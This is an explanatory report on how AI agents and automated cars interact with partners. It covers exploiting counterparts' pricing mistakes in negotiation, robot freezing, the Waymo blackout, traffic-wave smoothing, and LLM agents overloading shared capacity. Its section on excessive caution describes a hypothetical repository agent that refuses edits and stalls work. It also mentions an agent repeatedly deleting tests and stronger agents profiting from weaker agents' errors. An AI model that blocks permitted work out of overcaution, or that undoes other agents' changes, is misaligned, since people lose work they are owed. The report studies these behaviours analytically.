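A duty not to profit from mistakes depends on what the stronger agent can see. In Liang and Xu's contracts, suppose the buyer agrees to pay $3,000 for 60 units. If demand is high, it can expect to sell nearly all of them for about $3,595 and make a profit of $595. If demand is low, it can expect to sell about 40 for $2,395 and lose $605. The seller cannot tell whether demand is high or low, so it has no evident mistake to correct. But if the buyer agrees to pay $3,700, the seller can work out that the buyer will lose money even if it sells every unit at $60.

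Sellers' errors were easier to spot because both sides knew the production cost. Of the 138 loss-making errors that Liang and Xu classified, 29 were sellers accepting less than their costs, which the buyer could have caught with a single multiplication. In Zhu and colleagues' study, sellers that charged more than the retail price could also have caught the buyer's error, because both sides knew that price. None of these experiments measured what would happen if agents refused such deals.

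Courts already recognise a version of this duty. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields*, a 1939 English case, a seller quoted a price for hare skins per pound when it meant per piece, and so offered them at about a third of the proper price. The buyer could not enforce the contract because it must have realised the offer was a mistake.

Software complicates this because a program does not realise anything in the legal sense. In 2017 a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led to trades at about 250 times the market rate, in favour of the trading firm B2C2. Quoine cancelled the trades, but in 2020 a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled against it, looking at what B2C2's programmer had known rather than what the program did. That ruling does not settle the harder case of a language-model agent that notices a mistake and writes it down in its reasoning.

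If the audit firm's cheap agent quotes $900 for work that rival firms price at about $9,000, the library owner's agent can ask whether $900 is a daily rate. If someone at the firm confirms that $900 is the full price, the owner can fairly accept it.

### Market rules

A marketplace can protect weak agents without relying on strong agents to show restraint. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested one way to do this with 344 people who negotiated the sale of a web domain in pairs. After some pairs agreed on a deal, a neutral AI intermediary interviewed each side in private and proposed a new version, which replaced the old one only if both accepted. Participants adopted the proposal 87% of the time. They rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than pairs without the intermediary did.

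Fixing the price first matters because a buyer can then safely reveal an urgent deadline. But the intermediary rarely changed the price and mostly added other useful terms, so a deal can improve for both sides and still be lopsided. The negotiators were people, so the result may not hold for a weak agent that accepts whatever the intermediary proposes.

A marketplace could also collect offers for a minute and release them together. This would remove the reward for answering first that Bansal and colleagues observed, though they did not test this remedy. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) discusses auctions as a fairer way to allocate resources among agents.

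The effect of such rules can depend on the model. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, with no conversation, the buyer's share in deals between two copies of GPT-5-mini rose from 42% to 51%. With Google's two stronger models, the same rule shifted profit towards the seller. A marketplace would therefore have to test a rule with the models its customers actually use, and test it again when those models change.

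## Avoiding excessive caution and exploitation

Too much caution can block or surprise others and invite them to push ahead, even though waiting usually looks safe when an agent cannot tell what a stranger will do. For example, the agent in the payments repository could refuse to touch any file that someone else has edited recently, and ask a maintainer each time. That would prevent most clashes, but the bug might stay unfixed for days, and other contributors could learn to claim a file by editing it first. The evidence from robots and cars is much stronger for blocking than for exploitation.

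### The freezing robot problem

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes a cautious robot that tries to cross a crowd by predicting where each person will walk and looking for a path that avoids them all. Once the crowd is dense enough, the robot finds every path forward unsafe, so it stops or takes a detour, although a person could usually walk straight through.

Excessive caution comes partly from uncertainty. A simple predictor assumes that people keep the same speed and direction, with small random changes that add up over time. Trautman (2013) explains in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that the area where each person might be grows with every step the robot looks ahead, until no clear path remains.

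Engineers had therefore tried to prevent freezing by predicting each person's path more accurately. Trautman showed that a robot can freeze even with perfect predictions of where everyone is heading. Suppose two people walk side by side down the middle of a corridor 3 metres wide and take up 1.4 metres of it, leaving 0.8 metres on either side. A robot 0.6 metres wide that needs 0.2 metres clear on each side requires a 1-metre gap, so it has no way through. In practice the pair would move over by 20 centimetres, but the robot doesn't plan for that because it treats their paths as fixed.

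Trautman's alternative predicts all the paths together, including the robot's own, and favours combinations in which people and the robot make way for each other. Trautman tested it against other methods in 488 runs through a busy university dining hall. With nearly one person per square metre, the best version did about as well as a robot steered by a person. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Excessive caution was dangerous as well as slow. In one run, a robot that expected nobody to make room for it swerved so far that it hit a wall.

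The joint method depends on people noticing the robot and making room. *Frozone* (2020) presents a method that instead steers a robot away from places where it might get stuck. This reduced freezing but could not eliminate it without people's cooperation. Some people will be looking at their phones, so a robot that expects others to move still has to check that they are moving and be able to stop if they aren't.

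### Larger margins at junctions

Automated cars can also cause trouble by driving more cautiously than people expect. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) examines recordings of Waymo and Lyft automated cars at junctions with a stop sign on every approach. When two cars' paths crossed, the researchers measured the time between the first car clearing the shared spot and the second reaching it, and calculated the hardest braking the second would have needed to avoid a collision.

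| First car, second car | Gap, Waymo data (s) | Gap, Lyft data (s) | Braking needed, Waymo data (m/s²) | Braking needed, Lyft data (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, human | 4.08 | 4.68 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Human, automated | 5.33 | 7.35 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Automated, human | 3.83 | 3.85 | 0.69 | 0.88 |

Automated cars, especially Lyft's, left longer gaps when they went second. But human drivers who went second needed to brake 30% harder behind a Waymo car than behind another human, and 44% harder behind a Lyft car. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that people slowed down late because they could not tell whether the automated car was yielding. That is plausible, although the recordings cannot show what the drivers were thinking. The braking was gentle on average, at less than a quarter of the 4 m/s² that UN Regulation 157 treats as comfortable, so the figures are better evidence of mild surprise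 than of near misses.

Human drivers seem to have taken advantage of the Lyft cars more often than the Waymo cars. In many cases where a human driver crossed ahead of a Lyft car, the Lyft car had been on course to arrive first. The Waymo cars approached junctions and pulled away more like human drivers do, and people pushed ahead of them less often. The comparison is only suggestive, because the Lyft cars drove in one town and the Waymo cars in six cities.

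### The yielding game

A simple game shows when pushing ahead pays. Two cars reach a narrow gap at the same time, and each can push or yield. Going first is worth 1, yielding is worth 0 and a crash costs each driver 100. If the other car yields with probability $p$, pushing is worth

$$p - 100(1-p) = 101p - 100$$

on average. That is positive only if $p$ is above 100/101, or about 99%. Pushing is a bad bet against human drivers if even one in fifty is distracted or stubborn. Against an automated car that always yields, it earns 1 every time.

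The automated car could remove this advantage by refusing to yield in about 1% of encounters, but the threat works only if the car is prepared to crash. If both sides refuse to yield once in every 101 encounters, they crash about once in 10,200, so a fleet with 20,000 such encounters a day would have roughly two crashes daily. The fleet would also gain nothing, because at those rates refusing and yielding both have an average payoff of zero, the same as always yielding.

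Deterrence also requires other drivers to learn how often the car refuses to yield. If a car yields 99% of the time, a driver who pushes in front of it 50 times has a 60% chance of succeeding every time, and could reasonably conclude that it always yields. Careless drivers and beginners are probably the slowest to learn, and they are also the drivers the car most needs to avoid. The safe-distance rule doesn't allow the threat anyway, since a car with right of way must still prevent a crash if it can.

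Enforcement can reduce the incentive to cut in without anybody crashing. If a driver who cuts in has a probability $d$ of receiving a fine worth $F$, pushing ahead of a car that always yields is worth $1 - dF$. A fine of 50 removes the gain once the authorities catch 2% of offenders. The cameras on automated cars could supply the evidence, though many people would object to a taxi fleet that reported on other drivers.

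### Whether people exploit cautious machines

The game is based on the assumption that people will take an advantage once they notice it. Experiments with small sums of money suggest that many will, at least in some countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared about 600 people in Japan with about 600 in the United States. In one of the study's games, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player, who then chooses either 70 points each or 100 for themselves and nothing for the first player. The second player chooses after the first has cooperated, so taking the 100 is as safe as pulling out in front of a car that has stopped.

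In the United States, 75% of second players shared with a human partner but only 34% with an AI agent. In Japan the figures were 66% and 56%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The Americans were not acting out of distrust, since 83% of those in this role had expected the AI agent to cooperate. Americans who took advantage of an AI agent also felt less guilty than their Japanese counterparts, rating their guilt at 0.7 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.5 in Japan.

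A second game, in which both players choose at the same time, showed the same pattern less strongly. Americans cooperated with people 49% of the time and with AI agents 36%, while Japanese players cooperated with both at almost the same rate (41% and 42%). Both games lasted one round and paid a bonus of about two dollars at most, so they are weak evidence of how people would behave on the road.

Cooperative machines may also lead people to do less. *The art of compensation* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) models groups that risk losing everything unless enough members contribute. Some members, representing AI agents, had fixed behaviour, and the rest copied whoever was doing best. When the risk was high, the adaptive members contributed much less if the fixed ones cooperated, and more if the fixed ones did too little. This is a mathematical model of learning, so it shows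 how such a habit could spread but not whether people behave this way.

*Driver responses to encountering automated vehicles in an urban environment* (2017), by the British transport research company TRL, tested this more directly in a driving simulator. Researchers told 60 drivers that automated cars avoid risks and obey traffic laws, then asked them to cross a stream of traffic. The drivers accepted gaps averaging 4.62 seconds when 20% of the cars were automated and 4.42 seconds when 80% were. But the gap they accepted did not depend on whether the car they pulled out in front of was automated.

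TRL also gave the drivers an overtaking task, in which most waited for the approaching car to pass. Drivers pulled out in front of a clearly recognisable automated car in 21 of 120 drives and a human-driven one in 9 of 120, too few for TRL to draw a conclusion. The volunteers were mostly patient drivers, with an average age of 48. More importantly, all the simulated cars behaved the same way, so the volunteers could not learn from experience that automated cars give way more readily.

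*Behavioral adaptation in mixed traffic* (2026), a Penn State simulator study, had 36 participants drive in traffic where 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the cars were automated and drove defensively. As the share of automated cars rose, aggressive drivers became more assertive both when turning left across traffic and when changing lanes. Moderate drivers became more assertive only when changing lanes, and defensive drivers did not change significantly in either situation.

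The two simulator studies are compatible if drivers exploit an automated car's caution only after experiencing it, and if those who do are mainly the more aggressive ones. This reading is tentative because the Penn State groups averaged only 12 people. A simulator also removes the fear of a real crash, which is what deters pushing in the yielding game. Some people may even become more careful around automated vehicles. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* reports a survey in which pedestrians said they were more cautious around them than around ordinary vehicles in all but one of the situations they considered.

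### Holding one's ground safely

A car can avoid some contests by showing early what it will do. If it is going to yield, it can begin slowing well before the junction, and if it has priority, it can move off promptly. The differences between the Waymo and Lyft cars suggest that people challenge a car less when it drives in a way they recognise. But if a car always looks ready to go and then stops whenever another driver challenges it, regular commuters will notice and the signal will stop working.

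Traffic rules sometimes give nobody priority. *Confident but incomplete*, a study of drivers' behaviour in deadlocks, describes a T-junction where drivers must give way to traffic from the right. If two drivers want to turn left and a third wants to go straight on, each must yield to one of the others, so all three could wait indefinitely if they follow the rule.

Gradual assertion can help a car avoid both excessive caution and exploitation. The car edges forward, slowly enough to stop almost immediately, to test whether other drivers will let it through without relying on them to do so. At 1 m/s, with a response time of half a second and braking of 4 m/s², it needs only about 63 centimetres to stop. This works at walking pace, but a car merging at motorway speed cannot make a similarly small move and then stop.

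In the repository, the agent could announce that it will restore the deleted test the next morning unless somebody objects. This gives the others time to respond without blocking the work if they don't. The agent could also start with a small change that is easy to undo. If another agent keeps deleting tests, the owner can restrict its permissions, which is safer than letting the two agents keep undoing each other's changes.

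### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's robotaxis showed on 20 December 2025 how a cautious fallback can fail on a large scale. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, affecting about 130,000 customers (Smart Cities Dive, 2025), and left many traffic lights dark.

Waymo's cars are designed to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. In some cases, however, a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can proceed. The worker advises the car on the safest action but does not drive it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

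Waymo (2026) later gave a California regulator a timeline of the day. Some signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and answers began to arrive late. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service and worked faster to park the cars or return them to their depots. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

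Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, and in more than 96% of them the car then drove on by itself. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as congestion and erratic human drivers, so it does not measure the effect of the dark signals alone.

According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, people had to retrieve at least 63 cars manually. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The Voice of San Francisco reported testimony that city staff had called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and that one of them had spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants in total.

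Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark part of a city as blacked out, which gives cars there the reason the signals are dark. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told city supervisors that the cars then don't need to contact remote staff about the signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo describes the cars as crossing "more decisively". This makes their driving more assertive, but it removes a human check only where the company already knows the cause of the problem.

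### One fallback, many copies

Waiting for confirmation is reasonable for a single car, because someone normally answers promptly and other drivers can often get around it in the meantime. It fails when hundreds of identical cars need an answer at once, and this failure can appear suddenly as a fleet grows.

Suppose 500 cars are driving through a blackout, each moving car asks for help every ten minutes, and the support staff can answer 60 requests a minute. The cars send 50 requests a minute, so the staff keep up and there is almost no waiting. With 60% more cars, 800 in total, there are 80 requests a minute and a queue forms. It grows until 200 cars are stopped in the road, because the 600 still moving then send only 60 requests a minute, which the staff can answer. Each time a car stops for help, it waits more than three minutes.

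Robotaxis usually run into difficulties at different times, so a fairly small staff can serve a large fleet. In a blackout, they all run into the same difficulty at once. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have needed to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent. Smith also questions whether a car has reached a safe state at all if it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not.

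According to Fortune (2025), the self-driving safety expert Philip Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" and saw no sign that the cars' software had failed. The distinction helps to assign responsibility, but a fallback that relies on human help works only if enough people are available, so its designers have to plan for the supply of help as well as the software.

Since then, other shared causes have stopped Waymo's cars. In July 2026, idling cars ran out of charge in holiday gridlock and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In November, several got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days after Campbell's report, Waymo paused its whole San Francisco service before the next storms arrived (Barmann, 2026,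 *Monday Morning Headlines*). Pausing early leaves people without rides, but it lets the cars wait in depots instead of traffic lanes.

Software agents can create the same kind of queue. If the service that runs the payments library's tests breaks down, every agent's tests fail at once. Twenty agents might each ask the maintainers what to do, and a message about a real security flaw could get lost among the duplicates. The maintainers could post one notice that every agent checks before asking, much as Waymo now marks a blackout. An agent that has to wait should also keep its unfinished work in a separate copy so that it doesn't hold up others.

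It is less clear whether language-model agents yield too readily to each other. Some experiments suggest that they do, such as the bridge game in which copies of Grok waited for each other, and the team discussions in which models compromised instead of deferring to their expert. But neither experiment was designed to measure yielding, and in price negotiations the stronger models often held out for more. How readily agents yield probably depends heavily on the task and the instructions.

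Identical copies of an agent can also keep waiting for each other, because they tend to reach the same decision. They can break the tie by choosing at random. If each of two copies goes ahead with probability one half in every round, there is a one-half chance that exactly one moves, so this takes two rounds on average. Both will sometimes move at once, so this method is suitable only where a clash does little harm, as when Git rejects the second of two conflicting changes.

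## How a few agents change the behaviour of the whole population

A stalled robotaxi affects other drivers by blocking the road, but a moving car affects them too. The driver behind reacts to it, and each driver further back reacts to the one ahead. On a busy road, these reactions can cause a jam without any obstacle, and one car that drives differently can clear it. Two studies from 2026 suggest that groups of language-model agents also behave in ways that tests of single agents would miss, though only partly for the same reasons.

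### Jams without an obstacle

Suppose a line of cars is travelling at 8 m/s and one driver briefly slows by 0.5 m/s. The driver behind reacts slightly late, so the gap shrinks, and they brake a little harder to restore it. If each driver slows by 10% more than the one ahead, the twentieth car back slows by 3.4 m/s and the thirtieth has to stop. Cars then leave the front of the jam while others join the back, so this stop-and-go wave travels backwards along the road. If each driver slowed by 10% less than the one ahead, the twentieth car would slow by only 0.06 m/s, which is too little to notice.

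Sugiyama and colleagues demonstrated stop-and-go waves in Japan in 2008 by having about 20 people drive around a ring, each following the car in front. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017) describes this as the first experiment to show that waves can form without a bottleneck or a lane change. A ring has no junctions or merging lanes that could cause the waves, and a disturbance that reaches the last car passes to the first, so researchers can watch it grow without miles of road.

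### One controlled car on a ring

Stern and colleagues repeated the experiment with 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane ring 260 metres around, and tried to remove the waves by controlling the speed of one car, which a person steered throughout. University employees drove the others and were told to drive as if in rush hour and to catch up whenever a gap opened ahead. These instructions kept them from smoothing the traffic themselves, but may also have produced stronger waves than ordinary driving would. A wave appeared in all three experiments, after 55 to 161 seconds.

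The most successful method, FollowerStopper, tries to hold a steady speed close to the traffic's average. When the car ahead speeds up, the controlled car lets a gap open, and it uses up that gap when the car ahead brakes. It covers the same distance in the same time with much less braking. To do this safely, it compares the gap with three thresholds:

$$x_k = x_k^0 + \frac{c^2}{2d_k}, \qquad k = 1, 2, 3$$

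Here $c$ is the speed at which it is closing on the car ahead (zero if it is not closing), the minimum gaps $x_k^0$ are 4.5, 5.25 and 6 metres, and the braking rates $d_k$ are 1.5, 1 and 0.5 m/s². The thresholds divide the possible gaps into regions:

| Gap to the car ahead | Region | Speed the controller asks for |
|---|---|---|
| More than $x_3$ | Safe | The desired speed |
| Between $x_2$ and $x_3$ | Adaptation | Between the desired speed and the speed of the car ahead |
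| Between $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Adaptation | Between the speed of the car ahead and zero |
| Less than $x_1$ | Stopping | Zero |

Within the two adaptation regions, the commanded speed falls linearly as the gap shrinks. Suppose the car is travelling at its desired speed of 7.5 m/s behind a car travelling at 4.5 m/s. It is closing at 3 m/s, so the thresholds are 7.5, 9.75 and 15 metres. At a gap of 20 metres the controller keeps the commanded speed at 7.5 m/s, at 12 metres it sets it to about 5.8 m/s, and at 7 metres it commands a stop.

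Stern and colleagues also tried a trained driver who aimed for a steady speed, and a second controller that used only the car's own measurements. The table compares the first period in which a wave appeared with the best period under control.

| Control method | Spread of speeds | Fuel used | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| FollowerStopper | −80.8% | −42.5% | +14.1% |
| Trained driver | −49.5% | −22.1% | +9.8% |
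| Controller using only the car's own measurements | −54.7% | −28.1% | −2.5% |

With FollowerStopper, hard braking fell from 8.58 events per car per kilometre to 0.12. The trained driver's results show that the benefit comes from the style of driving and doesn't require automation, but the speed has to be chosen well. FollowerStopper worked best at 7.5 m/s, almost exactly the traffic's average. When the researchers raised the setting to 8 m/s, the car kept catching up with the one ahead and the wave returned. The second controller estimated the right speed from the car's own average over the previous 38 seconds, about one lap. It removed the first wave, but another formed while it was running, and it had to smooth that one too.

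The fuel savings are more convincing than the gains in throughput. In the FollowerStopper run, flow was highest (2,133 cars an hour) after the researchers had switched the controller off, so some of the 14.1% gain in throughput may have had another cause, such as drivers getting used to the track. In the third experiment, the ring carried 2,160 cars an hour before the wave and only 1,711 with the controller on. The researchers also ran each method only once.

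A simple calculation suggests why one controlled car can be enough to damp the wave. If 20 drivers each amplify a disturbance by 10%, it is 6.7 times as large after passing through all of them. A controlled car that passes on less than about 15% of the disturbance reaching it more than cancels this growth, so the wave shrinks on every lap. The other drivers on the ring cannot overtake the controlled car, so they all have to adapt to its speed.

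One controlled car in a ring of 21 is a penetration rate of just under 5%, but the ring also acts like a road with perfectly spaced automated cars, because the controlled car comes round again after every 20 human drivers. *A multi-class non-local macroscopic model with time delay* (2025) notes that a higher rate may be needed to smooth waves if the automated cars are unevenly spread. If one car in 20 is automated and the automated cars are scattered at random, 36% of them have at least 20 human drivers between them and the next automated car behind.

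### From the ring to the motorway

On 16 November 2022, researchers tried the same idea with a Toyota RAV4 in rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24, a four-lane motorway into Nashville. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) describes the controller, which calculates three accelerations and uses the lowest. One keeps the car safe even if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, one brings the car towards a target speed, and one allows for expected changes in the speed of the car ahead.

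Hayat and colleagues used roadside cameras to follow every vehicle near the RAV4 as it met a wave. Speed variance, a measure of how unevenly cars move, was 52% lower among cars up to 400 metres behind it than among cars up to 1,400 metres ahead. The ring-road table gives standard deviations, which are the square roots of variances. On that measure the motorway figure is a fall of 31%, from 4.4 to 3.1 m/s, so the effect was a good deal weaker than on the ring. It also faded with distance:

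| Cars included behind the RAV4 | Speed variance compared with cars ahead |
|---|---|
| Up to 200 m | −58% |
| Up to 600 m | −52% |
| Up to 800 m | −41% |
| Up to 1,000 m | −22% |
| Up to 1,200 m | −11% |
| Up to 1,400 m | +5% |

Oscillations reappeared about 600 metres behind the RAV4. Drivers there were as likely to amplify a disturbance as those in front of it, so a new wave could build up. Traffic two lanes away had waves throughout, which makes it more likely that the RAV4 caused the calm stretch, but the published comparison covers only one car and one wave.

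The test also showed that a careful controller could slow traffic down. The car's radar sometimes failed to detect the vehicle ahead. The controller could then underestimate the speed of traffic and fall back until the gap exceeded the radar's range, which would keep the car slow. Hayat and colleagues prevented this by having the controller gradually assume a larger gap, so that the car sped up until the radar detected the vehicle ahead again.

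### One hundred cars in Nashville

The RAV4 was one of 100 cars used to test several controllers on the same motorway from 14 to 18 November 2022. Nice, Bunting and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Mixed Autonomy Traffic Control*, report that the fleet drove 22,752 miles in 1,022 hours. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* explains that a central planner sent suggested speeds over the mobile network, and software on each car controlled how the car followed them.

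A hundred cars is a small number for a road that carries 6,000 to 8,000 vehicles an hour. At most 58 were smoothing inbound traffic at once, because the others were turning round, driving back or resting. On the last morning, one of the fleet's cars passed a given point every 22 seconds on average, which made them 2.0% to 2.7% of the traffic across all four lanes. That is about half the share on the ring, and drivers on this road could overtake.

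Nice and colleagues showed that researchers can equip and run such a fleet with hardware costing less than 3% of a car's price, but they did not evaluate whether the controllers improved traffic. The fleet also ran dozens of software versions during the week, which makes it hard to credit any change to one of them. Early claims of success were vague. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) mentions "preliminary evidence" of a significant impact, while researchers were still analysing the data. Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency* says that one equipped car could influence up to 20 others, the same as the number of other cars on the ring.

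*Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles*, a summary of the work on the central planner, reports that traffic density, the number of cars per kilometre, fell by 8% overall and by 52% while congestion was forming at bottlenecks. It doesn't state what the researchers compared these figures with. An 8% fall in density means that cars moved about 9% faster if the same number passed each hour, but it means no improvement if 8% fewer people drove that morning. The motorway results are therefore much better evidence for a local effect around a single car than for a benefit to the whole road.

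### When automated cars make traffic worse

Most automated cars are designed to follow the car ahead at a distance their makers consider safe, not to smooth traffic. Keeping that distance can reduce the number of cars a road carries. *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow* (2022) reports experiments in which lines of cars with a larger share of automated ones had a lower flow. In ring-road simulations, Lyu and colleagues found that the mix of automated and human-driven cars affects the highest flow a road can reach, and how much the flow falls and varies when traffic is denser than it is at that peak.

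Drivers are also more likely to cut in when the gaps are long. *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (2026) models drivers who exploit automated cars' caution by cutting into gaps of 12 metres in front of them, but who need 23 metres in front of a human driver. With half the cars automated, the road's capacity fell from about 1,400 to 1,300 cars an hour. Capacity rose again as the share of automated cars increased, but exceeded the all-human level only when that share was above 85%. *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (2026) simulates cars trained by trial and error and finds no loss of capacity, but only small gains until nearly every car was automated.

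Thresholds of 5% and 85% are compatible because the first is for smoothing waves and the second is for raising capacity. One car can smooth a wave by interrupting the chain of braking. Capacity depends on the average space each car takes up, so one car has only a small effect on it. If human drivers pass a point 1.8 seconds apart, a lane carries 2,000 cars an hour. Automated cars that follow at 1.2 seconds would raise this to 3,000 if they made up all the traffic, but to only 2,034 if they made up 5% of it. A few cautious cars likewise reduce capacity only slightly, unless other drivers respond by cutting in and braking.

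### Four agents and room for two

Language-model agents also compete for limited space, such as computing power or slots on a service that runs tests. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, studied this with the El Farol problem, named after a bar that is worth visiting only when it isn't too crowded. In each round, every agent decides, without talking to the others, whether to enter. An agent gains a point if it enters and there is room for everyone who came, or if it stays out and the bar is overcrowded. Otherwise it loses a point. The agents knew the capacity, the number of players and the attendance in the previous five to ten rounds.

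With four agents and room for two, groups of larger models (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the bar in 72.5% of rounds. Groups of smaller ones (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8%. Four agents that each flipped a coin would have done better than either. Their choices have 16 equally likely combinations, of which four have exactly three agents entering and one has all four, so

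$$P(\text{overload}) = \frac{4 + 1}{16} = 31.25\%$$

Mori and Johnson warn against concluding that larger models are worse at sharing. Besides model size, their runs differed in the personalities they gave the agents and in how they added randomness, and they report no confidence intervals. With three large-model agents and room for one, cautious agents overloaded the bar in 25% of rounds and optimistic ones in 89%, so an uneven mix of personalities could account for the gap between large and small models. All these models are also much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

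The coin-flip figure may also be too strict a standard, because the agents' instructions were to maximise their own points. If the other three flip coins, an agent wins half the time by entering and only one time in eight by staying out, so it has a good reason to enter more often. Four self-interested players choosing independently would reach a balance when both choices win equally often, which happens when each enters with a probability $p$ such that

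$$(1-p)^2(1+2p) = p^3$$

The left side is the chance that at most one of the other three enters, and the right side is the chance that all three do. The two sides are equal when each agent enters with a probability of about 0.65, which overloads the bar in 57% of rounds. The smaller models overloaded it slightly less often than this and the larger ones more often, but much of the overload in both groups may come from the incentives.

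Mori and Johnson attribute the overload mainly to similar reasoning. Agents that see the same history and think alike tend to enter together, so attendance varies more. If four agents' choices have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of attendance is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times what it would be if they chose independently. The same formula shows why Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

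But the agents' similar reasoning cannot by itself explain the 72.5% overload rate. If all four agents entered half the time and always together, they would overload the bar in 50% of rounds. With an average of two entrants per round, the highest possible rate is 66.7%, which occurs when three agents enter in two out of three rounds and nobody enters in the other. The larger models must therefore also have entered too often. Independent agents that each entered 74% of the time would produce about the same overload rate.

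The 72.5% figure is hard to reconcile with other figures in the paper. Mori and Johnson place 19 of 20 large-model agents from four-player runs in a group whose members entered an overcrowded bar in only about 21% of rounds on average. If the bar was overcrowded in 72.5% of rounds, with at least three agents inside each time, the average agent must have been in an overcrowded bar in at least 54% of rounds. The two sets of figures may come from different runs, but the 72.5% result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

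One agent that holds back could help such a group considerably. If three agents each enter 74% of the time and the fourth always stays out, the bar is overloaded only when all three enter, which happens about 41% of the time. But the fourth agent never gets a place, and the others may enter more often once they notice the extra room. A car that smooths a traffic wave gives up much less, since it travels at nearly the same average speed as everyone else.

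### A minority that does not change its mind

A few agents can also change what the rest of a group believes. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) found that a committed minority of agents that always push for the same decision can shift a population whose members judge soundly on their own. The population's normal behaviour before the minority arrived reliably predicted how it would respond, but tests of single agents did not. After the minority left, average behaviour moved back towards its old level. The agents were instructed to agree with one another, so groups with more freedom to disagree may be harder to shift.

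A simple model shows how a small minority can have a large effect. Suppose agents are reviewing a change to the payments library, and each would put the chance that it is safe to release at 20% if it worked alone. One agent in ten always reports 100%. The others take a weighted average of their own view and the group's average report, giving the group a weight of $w$. If $b$ is their view when alone and $s$ is the share of stubborn agents, the others end up at

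$$m = \frac{(1-w)\,b + w\,s}{1 - w(1-s)}$$

When the agents give equal weight to their own view and the group's ($w = 0.5$), their estimate rises from 20% to 27%. When they give the group's view 90% of the weight, it rises from 20% to 58%. The stubborn agents directly account for about 7 percentage points of this 38-point rise. The rest comes from the other agents reading each other's raised estimates and raising their own again. If the stubborn agents leave, $s$ becomes zero and the estimate gradually returns to 20%.

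### Feedback between neighbours

In traffic and in this model, agents react to each other's reactions, and the outcome depends on how much of a change each one passes on. If each driver brakes harder than the car ahead, a tap on the brakes becomes a jam. If reviewers rely mostly on one another, a few confident reports become the general view. In both cases, the few affect the rest only while they are present. On the ring, the wave came back after the researchers switched FollowerStopper off, and the agents' average behaviour moved back after the minority had gone.

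The comparison with traffic is limited because agents and drivers differ in whom they react to. A driver copies the speed of the car directly ahead, so a disturbance passes from car to car, takes time to spread and can die out on the way. Agents copy opinions across a network. Twenty agents in a repository may read the same comment within a minute, and an agent whose comments appear at the top of every discussion can have more influence than ten whose comments nobody opens. The penetration rate is therefore less informative for a group of agents than for traffic, and nothing corresponds to the 600 metres after which the RAV4's effect wore off.

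Drivers also have to respond to the car in front, while an agent can ignore another agent's comment. The repository's owner can use this by having each reviewer record its own judgement before it reads the others', which in effect lowers $w$. But agents that ignored each other completely would miss real warnings. The average speed of traffic is a sensible target for nearly every driver, but a group's average opinion can be wrong, and a minority that won't change its opinion may be the only part of the group that is right.

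When software agents share limited capacity, a queue is a better remedy than a steadying agent. Coin-flipping agents do better than the language models, but if nobody is served in an overloaded round, four of them fill only one of the two available places on average. A test service with two slots can put all requests in a queue, which never overloads the service and fills both slots whenever at least two agents are waiting.

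## Testing an agent against partners of mixed ability

A new agent may join the payments library with excellent scores from tests it took alone or with copies of itself, but these are weak evidence of how it will work with a cheap test-writer, an agent from another maker and two volunteers. The owner needs to test it with partners like these, in enough trials to find rare but serious failures. Makers of automated cars have the most experience of such testing. One of them, Waymo, has an excellent crash record, yet California barred its cars from freeways in November 2026.

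### Building a test population

The partners in a test should differ in the ways the agent's real partners will. Agents from other makers expose conflicting conventions that copies of the agent would not. Partners at several skill levels show how far the agent can adapt to weaker partners. Partners with other goals, such as passing every check by six o'clock, show whether the agent mistakes a different goal for incompetence. Some partners should be people, because the agent will work with people too.

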